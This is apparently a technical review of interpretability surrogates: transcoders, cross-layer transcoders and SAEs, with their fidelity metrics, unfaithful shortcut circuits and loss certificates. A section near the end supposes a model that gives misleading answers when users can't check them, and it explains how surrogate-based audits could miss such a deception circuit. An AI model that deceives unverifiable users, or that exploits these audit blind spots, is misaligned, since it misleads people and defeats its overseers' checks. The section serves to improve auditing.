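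In a graph with one feature, the output might get 80% of its input from the feature and 20% from an error node, while the feature gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, because only that fraction of the influence can be traced all the way back to the prompt. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. The output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8, or about 0.67. It is higher than the replacement score because it also counts influence that can be traced only part of the way back.

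The difference matters most for long paths. If 80% of the input is explained at every step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four. On one prompt, which the model completes with "telephone", the graph from a CLT had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The two kinds of surrogate explained almost the same share of each node's input, and much of the CLT's advantage in replacement score probably comes from its shorter paths. A CLT can shorten a path by merging several steps of the original model into one feature, so a better replacement score can also be a sign that the surrogate computes its output through different steps than the original.

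Researchers usually prune a graph before reading it, and Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. On an acronym prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A low score can therefore result from a poor transcoder or from too much pruning. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion models, separates these causes by using one type of node for what the transcoder failed to reconstruct and another for the contribution of features that the method left unexpanded to save effort. A developer needs a better transcoder to reduce the first, but only a larger graph to reduce the second.

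Neither score measures whether the graph explains attention. Because the local model fixes the attention patterns, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. When a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier word "Sally" but omits the interesting part, which is how the model found the word that had followed "Aunt" before. A perfect transcoder would raise both scores to 1 on this prompt, but the graph would still omit that step.

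### Do errors of the same size do the same harm?

FVU weights errors in every direction of activation space equally, but the rest of the model is more sensitive to some directions than others. In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with random errors of equal length. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts his finding that the SAE errors damaged the model's predictions more. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, they raised the KL divergence roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random errors did. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological because they seemed to concentrate in the directions where errors damage predictions most.

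Other researchers objected that a random error is too weak a baseline. Suppose an activation has 1,000 dimensions and the later layers depend on only ten of them. A random error puts about 1% of its squared length into those ten, so it barely affects the model's output. Almost any error related to the content of the text would change the output more. Two follow-up studies in the same year, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the random direction with the difference between two real activations. Engels and colleagues report that the effect disappeared with this baseline.

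The original finding also left unclear whether the SAEs were bad. An SAE would make errors in the directions that later layers depend on if it omitted some features, but also if it found the right features and got their strengths slightly wrong. The argument still supports a narrower conclusion, important for measurement, that two reconstructions with the same FVU can have very different effects on the output.

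Engels and colleagues instead looked for structure in the errors. They split the error of an SAE on an activation x into two parts,

x − SAE(x) = Bx + n(x)

where B is a matrix fitted by linear regression and n(x) is whatever the regression can't predict. If an SAE always captures only four fifths of some direction, the missing fifth is a fixed multiple of the activation and belongs to the linear part. If the size of the miss depends on which combination of features is present, it belongs mostly to the nonlinear part. On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The length of the error was even more predictable. A linear formula explained 70% to 95% of its variance in most cases, though less in the first and last few layers.

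The linear and nonlinear parts of the error respond differently to a larger dictionary. In the middle layers, wider SAEs with the same number of active features had a smaller linear error, but their nonlinear error stayed about the same over several sizes. Engels and colleagues infer that the linear part contains features the SAE has not learned yet, while the nonlinear part mostly does not. New SAEs trained on each part support this. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, and in some other layers the nonlinear error did shrink as the SAE grew.

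They also tried to reduce the error with a slower, more careful method of choosing feature strengths. This lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, which suggests that the encoder was only a small part of the problem. When they restored each part of the error separately inside the language model, it recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size. Developers therefore can't ignore the nonlinear part, and a larger dictionary alone may not remove it.

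### Neurons as a rival surrogate

Both studies are from 2024 and concern SAEs. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ask a similar question about transcoders by comparing them with the MLP's own neurons, a surrogate that takes much less compute. Neurons in the models they studied can have positive or negative activations, which they treat as separate features. For each token, they keep only the 32 to 128 strongest features and set the rest to zero.

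Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did worse than transcoders at both reconstruction and replacement. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons had a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average activation. They then passed each layer's pruned output through a trained linear map, which has about 6.6 million weights per layer, compared with about 1.3 billion for a transcoder with 262,000 features. With the map, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still had a higher FVU, and this held across several models.

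Two further corrections, a direct linear path from the layer's input and an extra learned vector for each neuron, each lowered the neurons' FVU but not the KL divergence. By the repair test, reconstruction error was uninformative here, because removing much of it brought the predictions no closer to the original model's. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

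This seems to conflict with Engels and colleagues' finding that restoring the linear part of the error helped. A difference between the experiments may explain why. Engels and colleagues restored the exact values that a single, otherwise uncorrected SAE had missed. Shabalin and Piotrowski added their linear path to a model whose maps they were already training to match the output, and that training may have already removed the part of the error that affected the output.

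In graphs with 10 to 100 features per token, transcoders from Gemma Scope, an open collection from Google DeepMind, had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski class the replacement score with FVU as a measure of reconstruction. The neurons do better on KL divergence, so a team can make either surrogate look better by reporting only the replacement score or only KL divergence.

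### Which features carry the fidelity?

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron. In a Gemma Scope transcoder two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9% of the dictionary but 63.8% of all activations. In 11 of the 13 transcoders tested, neuron features made up a larger share of the active features in the second half of the layers than in the first, though the share was usually less than twice as large.

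To see which features imitate the layer's response to small changes, the researchers compared Jacobians. On a given token, a transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term per active feature:

J = Σ dᵢeᵢᵀ

where eᵢ is the direction that activates feature i and dᵢ is the direction it outputs. Alignment is the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP's true Jacobian. For the layer from the first section that multiplies two numbers, the slopes at (1, 2) are 2 and 1. A surrogate with slopes of 2 and 0 would have an alignment of 0.89, and one with slopes of 1 and −2 would have an alignment of zero.

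In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3. Its neuron features alone reached the same value, while the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. In the late layers, pruned neurons with no trained correction matched the transcoder or beat it, often by 0.1 to 0.2. That comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because they are part of the MLP and their slopes are terms of its Jacobian. The difference between the two groups of transcoder features is harder to dismiss, because both groups came from the same training.

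In a case study of addition in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of the relevant neuron features lowered accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features contributed to the same part of the activation without strongly affecting the answer.

The researchers then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed and counted the features that appeared in both. These transcoders were of the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token:

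| Features in the dictionary | Found with both seeds | Share of the dictionary | Neuron features among those found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubled the number of stable features. The largest dictionary had 22,000 stable features, close to the 20,480 that the layer's neurons already provide when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. A developer who looked only at reconstruction error would miss this instability, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts as estimation error.

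The features a transcoder learns also depend on how they are initialised. When the researchers initialised the features at the directions of neurons, the share whose input direction resembled a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same reconstruction loss faster. Two very different dictionaries can therefore have the same reconstruction error, so a researcher can't use the error to determine which of them describes the model.

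JumpReLU transcoders, where a feature is active only above a learned threshold, are an important exception to the seed result. In one with a dictionary of 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred across seeds, and at most one in five of those was a neuron feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't yet explain the others. The Jacobian results come from Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU, while the poor stability was found in TopK transcoders, so the evidence doesn't show that the same features fail both tests. The paper's summary that only neuron features correspond stably to the MLP is stronger than its appendix supports.

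Transcoders find some things that neurons lack, most clearly bigrams, which are pairs of words such as "social security". For each of 1,500 bigrams, the researchers picked the single feature or neuron that best detected it and looked at the text that activated that feature or neuron most. In Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the bigram for 75.6% of the selected transcoder features and none of the selected neurons. The result also depends on how the transcoder is trained. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 21.7% for one trained so that smaller portions of its dictionary also had to reconstruct the layer. The researchers are unsure whether the original model represents these bigrams as separate features or whether a transcoder creates them because common phrases make reconstruction easier.

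Their study covers dense base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, run mostly on English text, and almost all of its transcoders are single-layer. They measured slopes but did not test larger interventions, and they relied on automated judgements of interpretability. Newer models often use a mixture of experts, in which only some of the MLP's neurons run on each token. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons matched bigrams 20.1% of the time, so the comparison may give different results for these models.

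### Training on the output

If reconstruction error is a poor guide to the prediction, a developer can train the surrogate on the prediction directly by including in the loss the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and those of the model with the surrogate in place. Suppose a layer outputs two unrelated numbers, the first with a variance of 9 and the second with a variance of 1, and the surrogate can reproduce only one. A surrogate trained on reconstruction will reproduce the first, for an FVU of 10%. If the later layers use only the second number, this surrogate drops all the information the prediction depends on. Training on the prediction would make the surrogate reproduce the second number instead, which leaves the model's prediction unchanged even though the FVU is 90%.

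Training a surrogate on reconstruction error takes less compute than training it on an output loss. Ameisen and colleagues recorded the original model's activations once and trained their CLTs on the stored data. With an output loss, the developer has to run the language model with the surrogate inserted, and backpropagate the error through its layers, at every training step.

A more serious problem is that the surrogate can match the original's output through a different mechanism. Suppose two layers output 4 and 6, and the prediction depends on their sum. Surrogates that output 9 and 1 have no output error, although each is off by 5. A reconstruction loss would penalise both. Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLT to reproduce every layer instead of only the final output because they hoped this would keep it closer to the original's mechanisms. The surrogate can also discard information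 that wasn't needed for the training text. In the example with two numbers, the one with the larger variance might be useless for ordinary prose but essential for computer code.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their linear maps on FVU and KL divergence together. The FVU term discourages large errors in individual layers, and the KL term focuses training on the remaining errors that affect the prediction. The developer has to choose how to weight the two terms. A low KL divergence on text similar to the training data also becomes weaker evidence once the maps have been trained to minimize it, much as a low reconstruction error is weak evidence for an ordinary transcoder.

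This training complicates the main comparison between neurons and transcoders. The neurons had a correction map trained partly on the output, and the transcoders did not have the same map, so the neurons' lower KL divergence could come from the neurons themselves, from the output loss or from both. The map clearly matters a great deal, because neurons without it did badly. Giving the transcoders an identical map, trained the same way, would show how much of their gap comes from their features and how much from a training loss that did not include the prediction.

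## Can a transcoder match the outputs and still compute them differently?

A transcoder with no reconstruction error could still compute its outputs by different steps from the MLP it imitates. A transcoder is mechanistically faithful if both its steps and its outputs match the MLP's. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms can sort a list, so the sorted list doesn't reveal which one was used.

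The problem became more serious when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An accurate SAE with understandable features is unlikely to mislead anyone about what an activation contains, but a transcoder can match the original outputs on the test inputs while computing them differently, and then fail to match them on other inputs.

Imitating the model one layer at a time limits how far a transcoder's steps can differ from the model's. Similarly, two sorting programs that hold the same numbers in memory after every step probably use the same algorithm. But a toy model by Olah, of Anthropic, shows that a transcoder can compute differently from the original even within a single layer. Olah calls the result preliminary and asks readers to place little confidence in it.

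### A feature for one repeated input

The original model in Olah's example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It needs two neurons per number, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each number in a training list is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists learns almost exactly the same features as the original.

Olah then set 5% of the training inputs to the same vector, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature, which Olah calls a datapoint feature, that responds to p and outputs p. The original model has no such feature, since it handles each number separately.

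A simplified datapoint feature has a strength of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). On p its strength is 1, and it correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three places. The original needs three active neurons for this, so the datapoint feature uses two fewer. If the sparsity penalty is λ per active feature and p makes up a fraction r of the data, this lowers the average penalty per input by 2rλ. This fits Olah's finding that datapoint features form when the amount of repetition times the penalty strength is large enough.

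A datapoint feature is accurate if the original model has memorised the same input, as language models very likely have with some texts. We can't use reconstruction error to distinguish this case from the toy example, because the transcoder's output is right in both.

### Matching the slopes

The difference appears when the input changes. If the first number in p rises to 1.1, the original returns (1.1, 1, 1) in the first three places, while the datapoint feature returns (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The original's Jacobian for these three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input, while the datapoint feature's Jacobian is all ones.

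Olah therefore tries "Jacobian matching", which adds a penalty to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6.

Calculating the full matrices for every token would be very expensive. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, each matrix has almost 17 million entries. Olah replaces the penalty with an average over random vectors v:

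E_v [ K · ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖² ]

The constant K corrects for the length of v. If each entry of v is randomly +1 or −1, K is 1. In the example, v has three entries and therefore eight possible values. The squared difference is 12 for the two values whose signs all agree and 4 for the other six. The average over all eight is 6, the same as the full penalty. The product of a Jacobian and v is the rate at which the outputs change as the input moves in the direction v. A computer can calculate this product without constructing the Jacobian.

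Slopes, which make up the Jacobian, are a better guide to the mechanism than raw weights. Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, or reordering the neurons, doesn't change what a ReLU layer computes, so the Jacobian stays the same. Across many inputs, the Jacobian also reflects which neurons are active together.

In the toy problem, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three numbers in p remained slightly distorted. Transcoders for real language models are still far from matching the original's Jacobian, since the one that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined in Gemma 3 4B had a Jacobian alignment of only about 0.3.

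A transcoder could also satisfy the penalty without becoming faithful. In the example, it could keep the datapoint feature and add a feature with strength ReLU(100x₁ − 99.99), which subtracts 0.01 times its strength from the second and third outputs. Two similar features would do the same for x₂ and x₃. On p, each new feature has a strength of 0.01, so together they lower each output by only 0.0002, yet they correct all six slopes. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the first new feature switches off, and the transcoder outputs about 0.9 in all three places instead of (0.9, 1, 1).

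These additions would barely increase a penalty on the size of the features. A penalty on the number of active features would discourage them, because the transcoder now uses four features on p where the faithful solution uses three. Olah reports that the tanh penalty helps because it is closer to a count of active features.

A perfect match to the original model's Jacobian may be undesirable. A model in superposition might spread one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for whatever else those neurons represent. A transcoder that reproduced the small components would be copying a side effect of superposition. A moderate alignment score is therefore hard to interpret, because the transcoder could be leaving out these side effects or using a different mechanism.

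### Accurate copies with different parts

When researchers know the parts of the original model, they can check whether a surrogate recovers them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this with a controlled test model. A transcoder reached a normalised reconstruction error of 0.01, but the output directions of its features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with the true ones, or an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465.

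Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a related test with ordinary MLPs as students. They trained each one to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B, then counted how many of the layer's 10,240 neurons had a close counterpart in the student. A student of the same width had an FVU of 2.3% and counterparts for 72.6% of the neurons. A student one eighth as wide had an FVU of 15.2% and counterparts for 0.9%. The narrow student could have had counterparts for at most 12.5% of the neurons, so its width explains only part of the drop.

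One of the original neurons responds to opening brackets, and no neuron in the student closely resembled it. The student reproduced much of the original neuron's effect with other neurons, mainly one that responds to em dashes.

How much such differences matter depends on the kind of failure. Olah distinguishes failures of faithfulness, where the transcoder doesn't capture the true mechanism, from failures of simplicity, where it captures the mechanism in a needlessly complicated way. For example, a model might represent position in a line as one continuous quantity, while the transcoder uses fifty features for fifty ranges of positions. That description would be tedious to read but could still be true. Olah worries more about faithfulness because an unfaithful transcoder leads researchers to false conclusions, whereas a complicated one mainly slows them down. Many complaints about transcoders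 involve both, and Olah regards faithfulness as a matter of degree.

### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

A CLT has more freedom than a single-layer transcoder, because its early features can supply the outputs of later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested what a CLT does with this freedom on a small network that they built by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

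e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. Each true XOR adds 1 to the sum, so i is 1 only when both are true.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them responded to the four input combinations for which the answer is true and wrote the outputs of both layers directly. The other four each detected that one XOR was false and cancelled the corresponding outputs.

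Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, also reconstructed the network perfectly. Their second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the original neuron does.

A graph drawn from this CLT would show the inputs leading directly to i. In the real network, i depends on the first layer's results, and cutting the connection between the layers leaves i at zero for every input. The CLT therefore replaced a two-step computation with a one-step computation that gives the same answers.

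Several layers often strengthen the same feature. Because a CLT can write to later layers, it can represent that feature once instead of repeating it at every layer. To tell this apart from a skipped step, Lange and colleagues suggest breaking the connection between the layers for that feature in the original model. If the behaviour survives, the layers were probably contributing to it separately, but if it fails, the later layer needed the earlier one's result.

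### Why skipping a step is cheap

The usual tanh penalty adds little for additional output vectors, because it depends only on their joint length. Suppose a feature writes a vector to one layer and the value inside tanh is 1. The penalty is then tanh(1), or 0.76. If the feature writes vectors of that length to nine layers, the joint length is √9 = 3 times as long, and the penalty is tanh(3), or 0.995. Writing to eight more layers therefore adds 0.23, while activating another feature like the first would add 0.76.

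TopK CLTs have no such penalty, so they don't discourage extra output vectors. Zhuo and colleagues' version even encourages them. It ranks features by their strength multiplied by the joint length of their output vectors and keeps the highest, so writing to more layers improves a feature's chance of selection.

A lookup table for a realistic task would need far more features than the step-by-step computation, and that probably prevents many shortcuts. But the penalty depends on the features that are active on each input, so a table with a million entries is penalized no more than one with ten if only one entry is active at a time.

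Lange and colleagues propose adding the lengths of the output vectors, so that nine layers would count as 9 instead of 3. They had not tried this, but a researcher who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active features were spread across layers. The tanh may explain this, since tanh(9) is hardly larger than tanh(3).

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of output matrices from 3,240 to about 400. A CLT could still skip steps within those five layers.

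### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model well enough to repeat the XOR test on one, so Lange and colleagues tested a prediction of their explanation instead. If CLTs favour shortcuts, they should use many features in early layers and few in late ones.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer, often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Single-layer transcoders trained on the same model, with the same method and number of features per layer, had similar numbers of active features throughout, so the imbalance doesn't simply reflect how much information each layer contains.

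The Gemma 2 2B comparison used attribution graphs from an existing CLT and existing single-layer transcoders. In the CLT's graphs, nearly all of the positive contributions to the predicted token came from features in the first two layers. In the single-layer transcoders' graphs, the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result, because different teams had trained the two surrogates. A CLT is also supposed to represent a feature that persists across layers only once, where it first appears, so some concentration in early layers is expected even from a faithful CLT.

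The two surrogates also differed on a memorised text. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in a standard software licence, the model predicts "sell". In the single-layer transcoders, two groups of features worked together. One promoted forms of the word "sell", and the other promoted present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The CLT's graph had no counterpart to the verb features and looked like pure memorisation.

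The verb features do seem to reflect something in the original model. They were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. But these interventions don't prove that the model normally relies on the features to continue the real licence. Lange and colleagues call their evidence from language models indirect, and accept that the CLT's account could be right in this case.

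Later work supports part of their explanation. Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B in which layer 3 had 13.8 active features per token, although it was easy to reconstruct, while the last layer had only 0.9. They link both figures to the low penalty for writing from early layers to later ones. But the number of active features peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, near the middle of the model, and between layers 5 and 27 it had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct. A JumpReLU CLT trained on the same model peaked in the same layer. The strong concentration of active features in GPT-2's first layer therefore doesn't occur in every model.

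Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for shortcuts in the features of two public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer it read from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But we would expect the same pattern if a feature legitimately combined the work of neurons in several layers, so the correlation doesn't establish that the connections are unfaithful.

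### Does the mechanism matter if the behaviour agrees?

Readers of an early version of the XOR study disputed what it had shown. One wanted to see the CLT fail on inputs other than +1 and −1, and cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Another asked why the missing step mattered if a single layer could perform the whole task. The reply was that a CLT is supposed to show how the original solves the task, and that two mechanisms can differ even if they agree on every input. Repeated addition and long multiplication, for example, always give the same product.

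The XOR network itself can illustrate both positions. A one-step shortcut can calculate i as the sum of four first-layer features:

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

with one feature for each combination of signs. This sum equals the original's i for every input between −1 and 1, including fractions. Outside that range the two can differ. If a is 1.5, b is −1.5 and the other inputs are zero, the original gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0. A wider range of test inputs would therefore expose this shortcut, as the first reader hoped, but a test limited to values between −1 and 1 never would.

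An intervention can expose the shortcut while the inputs stay within that range. If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, both versions give 1. If a researcher then sets e to 0 after the first layer, the original's answer changes to 0, because only one XOR still appears to be true. The shortcut still gives 1, because it never uses e to calculate i.

I think the first reader is right that a difference no input can reveal is harmless to anyone who only wants to predict how an unmodified model will behave. But researchers also use circuits to decide which part of a model to edit or suppress, and for that purpose the shortcut is wrong even where its outputs match the original model's perfectly. Ordinary inputs can't show which mechanism the original model uses, so evidence for a particular circuit has to include interventions on that model.

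### Auditing a model through its surrogate

The same problem affects safety audits. Suppose a language model produces a misleading reply in two steps. It first computes a feature meaning "the user can't check this answer", then combines it with one meaning "this answer is wrong". A CLT could connect the words of the prompt directly to the misleading reply, as it connected the inputs directly to i in the XOR network. An auditor who searched the CLT for the intermediate features would not find them and might conclude that the model has no circuit for deception.

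An audit can also miss a circuit because it didn't examine that part of the computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, gives the hypothetical example of an audit that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no deception circuit, when there could be one in the other 70%. The survey also warns against checking only the features whose descriptions sound suspicious, because features with innocent descriptions can also contribute to deception.

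Current surrogates leave much of the original model's computation unexplained, so they could match its outputs and still compute them differently. On 100 prompts, the best CLT that Zhuo and colleagues tested averaged a replacement score of 0.617. About 38% of the influence from prompt to prediction therefore passed through at least one error node, where an auditor can't see what was computed. These were ordinary prompts that the original model completed correctly, so the score may be different on prompts that create an incentive to deceive.

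Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors state what they searched, for example the connections with the highest tenth of attribution scores, instead of claiming that no deception circuit exists. An audit that uses a surrogate should also report how faithful the surrogate's mechanism is, to the extent that this has been tested. Coverage alone isn't enough, because the CLT for the XOR network reconstructed everything and still omitted a step.

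Studying the original model directly doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained to perform group operations, which generalise operations such as addition. One team proposed an explanation of the networks' algorithm, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete, and a third showed that both teams' accounts were incomplete.

Auditors can check a positive finding more easily than a negative one. If a surrogate contains an apparent deception feature, they can alter the corresponding activations in the original and see whether its behaviour changes. This would help them reject a feature that exists only in the surrogate, like the datapoint feature in Olah's example. If they find no such feature, they have nothing to alter, but they can still test their procedure on a model built with a known deceptive mechanism, much as Lange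 and colleagues did with the XOR network. Success would show that the procedure can find that kind of mechanism, though another model might use a different one. Barez and colleagues therefore advise combining any such analysis with tests of the original model's behaviour, including tests designed to provoke the failure.

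## Can one bound combine reconstruction error, mismatch, complexity and task risk?

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal seek a weaker guarantee than mechanistic faithfulness. They replace a language model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction and ask whether the model still predicts well enough. Their "certificate" is an upper bound on the original model's loss, which they calculate from the version with the SAE. The bound contains a term for each of the four candidate causes of a gap between the two models: reconstruction error, mismatch, complexity and task risk.

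### Deriving the bound

The certificate involves three models:

- M is the original language model.
- S is M with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation at one layer.
- G is S restricted to a pool of features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal run the SAE on calibration text and put every feature that becomes active at least once into the pool. G ignores all other features. They call G the proxy.

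Each model has a task risk R, its average next-token loss, measured here in bits by using −log₂ instead of −ln. This loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the right token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore mix every prediction with a uniform guess:

p̃ = ½p + ½ · 1/V

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B, V is 128,256. A token that the model predicted with certainty now costs 1 bit, and one to which it gave no probability costs 17.97 bits. The losses of any two models on the same text can differ by at most the width of this range, Δ = 16.97 bits.

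The mixing also shrinks differences in loss between models. If M gives the correct token a probability of 10⁻⁵ and S gives it 10⁻⁷, their ordinary losses differ by 6.6 bits, but their smoothed losses differ by only 1.2 bits.

The proof has two steps. On any text, M's loss is at most S's loss plus the absolute difference between the two. Averaging over texts gives

R(M) ≤ R(S) + ε

where ε, the reconstruction-loss gap, is the average absolute difference. The other step goes from S to G. If every feature that is active on an input belongs to the pool, G and S make the same prediction. If at least one lies outside it, their losses differ by at most Δ. Let η, the support mismatch, be the share of inputs with a feature outside the pool. Then R(S) ≤ R(G) + Δη, and together

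R(M) ≤ R(G) + ε + Δη

For an SAE at layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, the right-hand side is 15.713 + 10.422 + 16.97 × 0.0090 = 26.29 bits. Guessing uniformly among all tokens gives a loss of log₂ V, or 16.97 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call any bound above that level vacuous, and this one even exceeds the largest loss that the smoothing allows.

### From a sample to a guarantee

A developer can only estimate R(G), ε and η from a finite number N of held-out texts, so the certificate adds an allowance for sampling error to each. With 95% confidence overall, the allowances are

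Δ√(ln 60 / 2N) for R(G), Δ√(ln 120 / 2N) for ε, and Δ√(ln 60 / 2N) for Δη

At layer 30, the three measured terms add up to 7.17 bits (6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049). With 10,000 samples, the allowances add 0.75 bits, so the bound is 7.92 bits. More samples would shrink the allowances but not the measured terms.

This version assumes that the developer fixed the pool before looking at the evaluation text. An optional, more conservative version holds for every pool of the same size at once. If the dictionary has m features and the pool has P, there are C(m, P) possible pools, and the allowance for R(G) becomes

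Δ√((ln C(m, P) + ln 60) / 2N)

The pool at layer 30 contains 130,700 of 131,072 features, which makes ln C(m, P) about 2,550. The allowance rises from 0.24 to 6.06 bits and the bound from 7.92 to 13.74.

### Results on three models

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal took existing SAEs for three models and tested them on 32-token sequences from C4, a collection of web text. The last three columns show how many samples the conservative bound needed to fall below uniform guessing, depending on how many features the SAE could use at once:

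| Model and layer | Proxy's loss | Uniform guessing | 16 features | 32 features | 128 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 7.36 | 15.62 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 6.42 | 17.97 | 5,008 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 6.21 | 16.97 | 774,261 | 61,383 | 1,008 |

All three models can get a useful certificate. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal warn against attributing the differences between rows to model size, because the SAEs and layers also differ.

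The layer made a large difference in Llama-3-8B. The last column is the value that the bound approaches as the number of samples grows:

| Layer | Proxy's loss R(G) | Loss gap ε | Mismatch η | Limit of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.9% | 26.3 |
| 8 | 15.14 | 9.85 | 1.4% | 25.2 |
| 12 | 12.12 | 6.83 | 2.0% | 19.3 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 5.2% | 17.1 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 2.0% | 12.5 |
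| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 1.2% | 10.7 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 0.9% | 10.6 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.3% | 7.2 |

No amount of data can certify layers 4 to 16, because their limits are above 16.97. Layers 20 to 30 all pass with enough data. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, the bounds for a fixed pool are about the same at every layer, so a developer can't assume that late layers are safer in every model.

### The reconstruction gap counts twice

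Subtract the loss gap from the proxy's loss in any row of the Llama table and the result is about 5.28 bits. That is the original model's own loss, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured at 5.289. The SAE made predictions worse on nearly every text, so the proxy's loss is simply the original's loss plus the gap. The bound then adds the gap again:

R(G) + ε + Δη ≈ R(M) + 2ε + Δη

At layer 4, only 5.29 of the bound's 26.29 bits come from the original model's own errors. Another 20.84 are the reconstruction gap, counted twice, and 0.15 are mismatch. Reading the bound's terms as shares of the problem would therefore be misleading, because it would attribute 60% to task risk and 40% to reconstruction. By the repair test, the term ε understates the effect of reconstruction on the bound by a factor of two, since an SAE that closed the gap by 1 bit would lower the bound by 2 bits.

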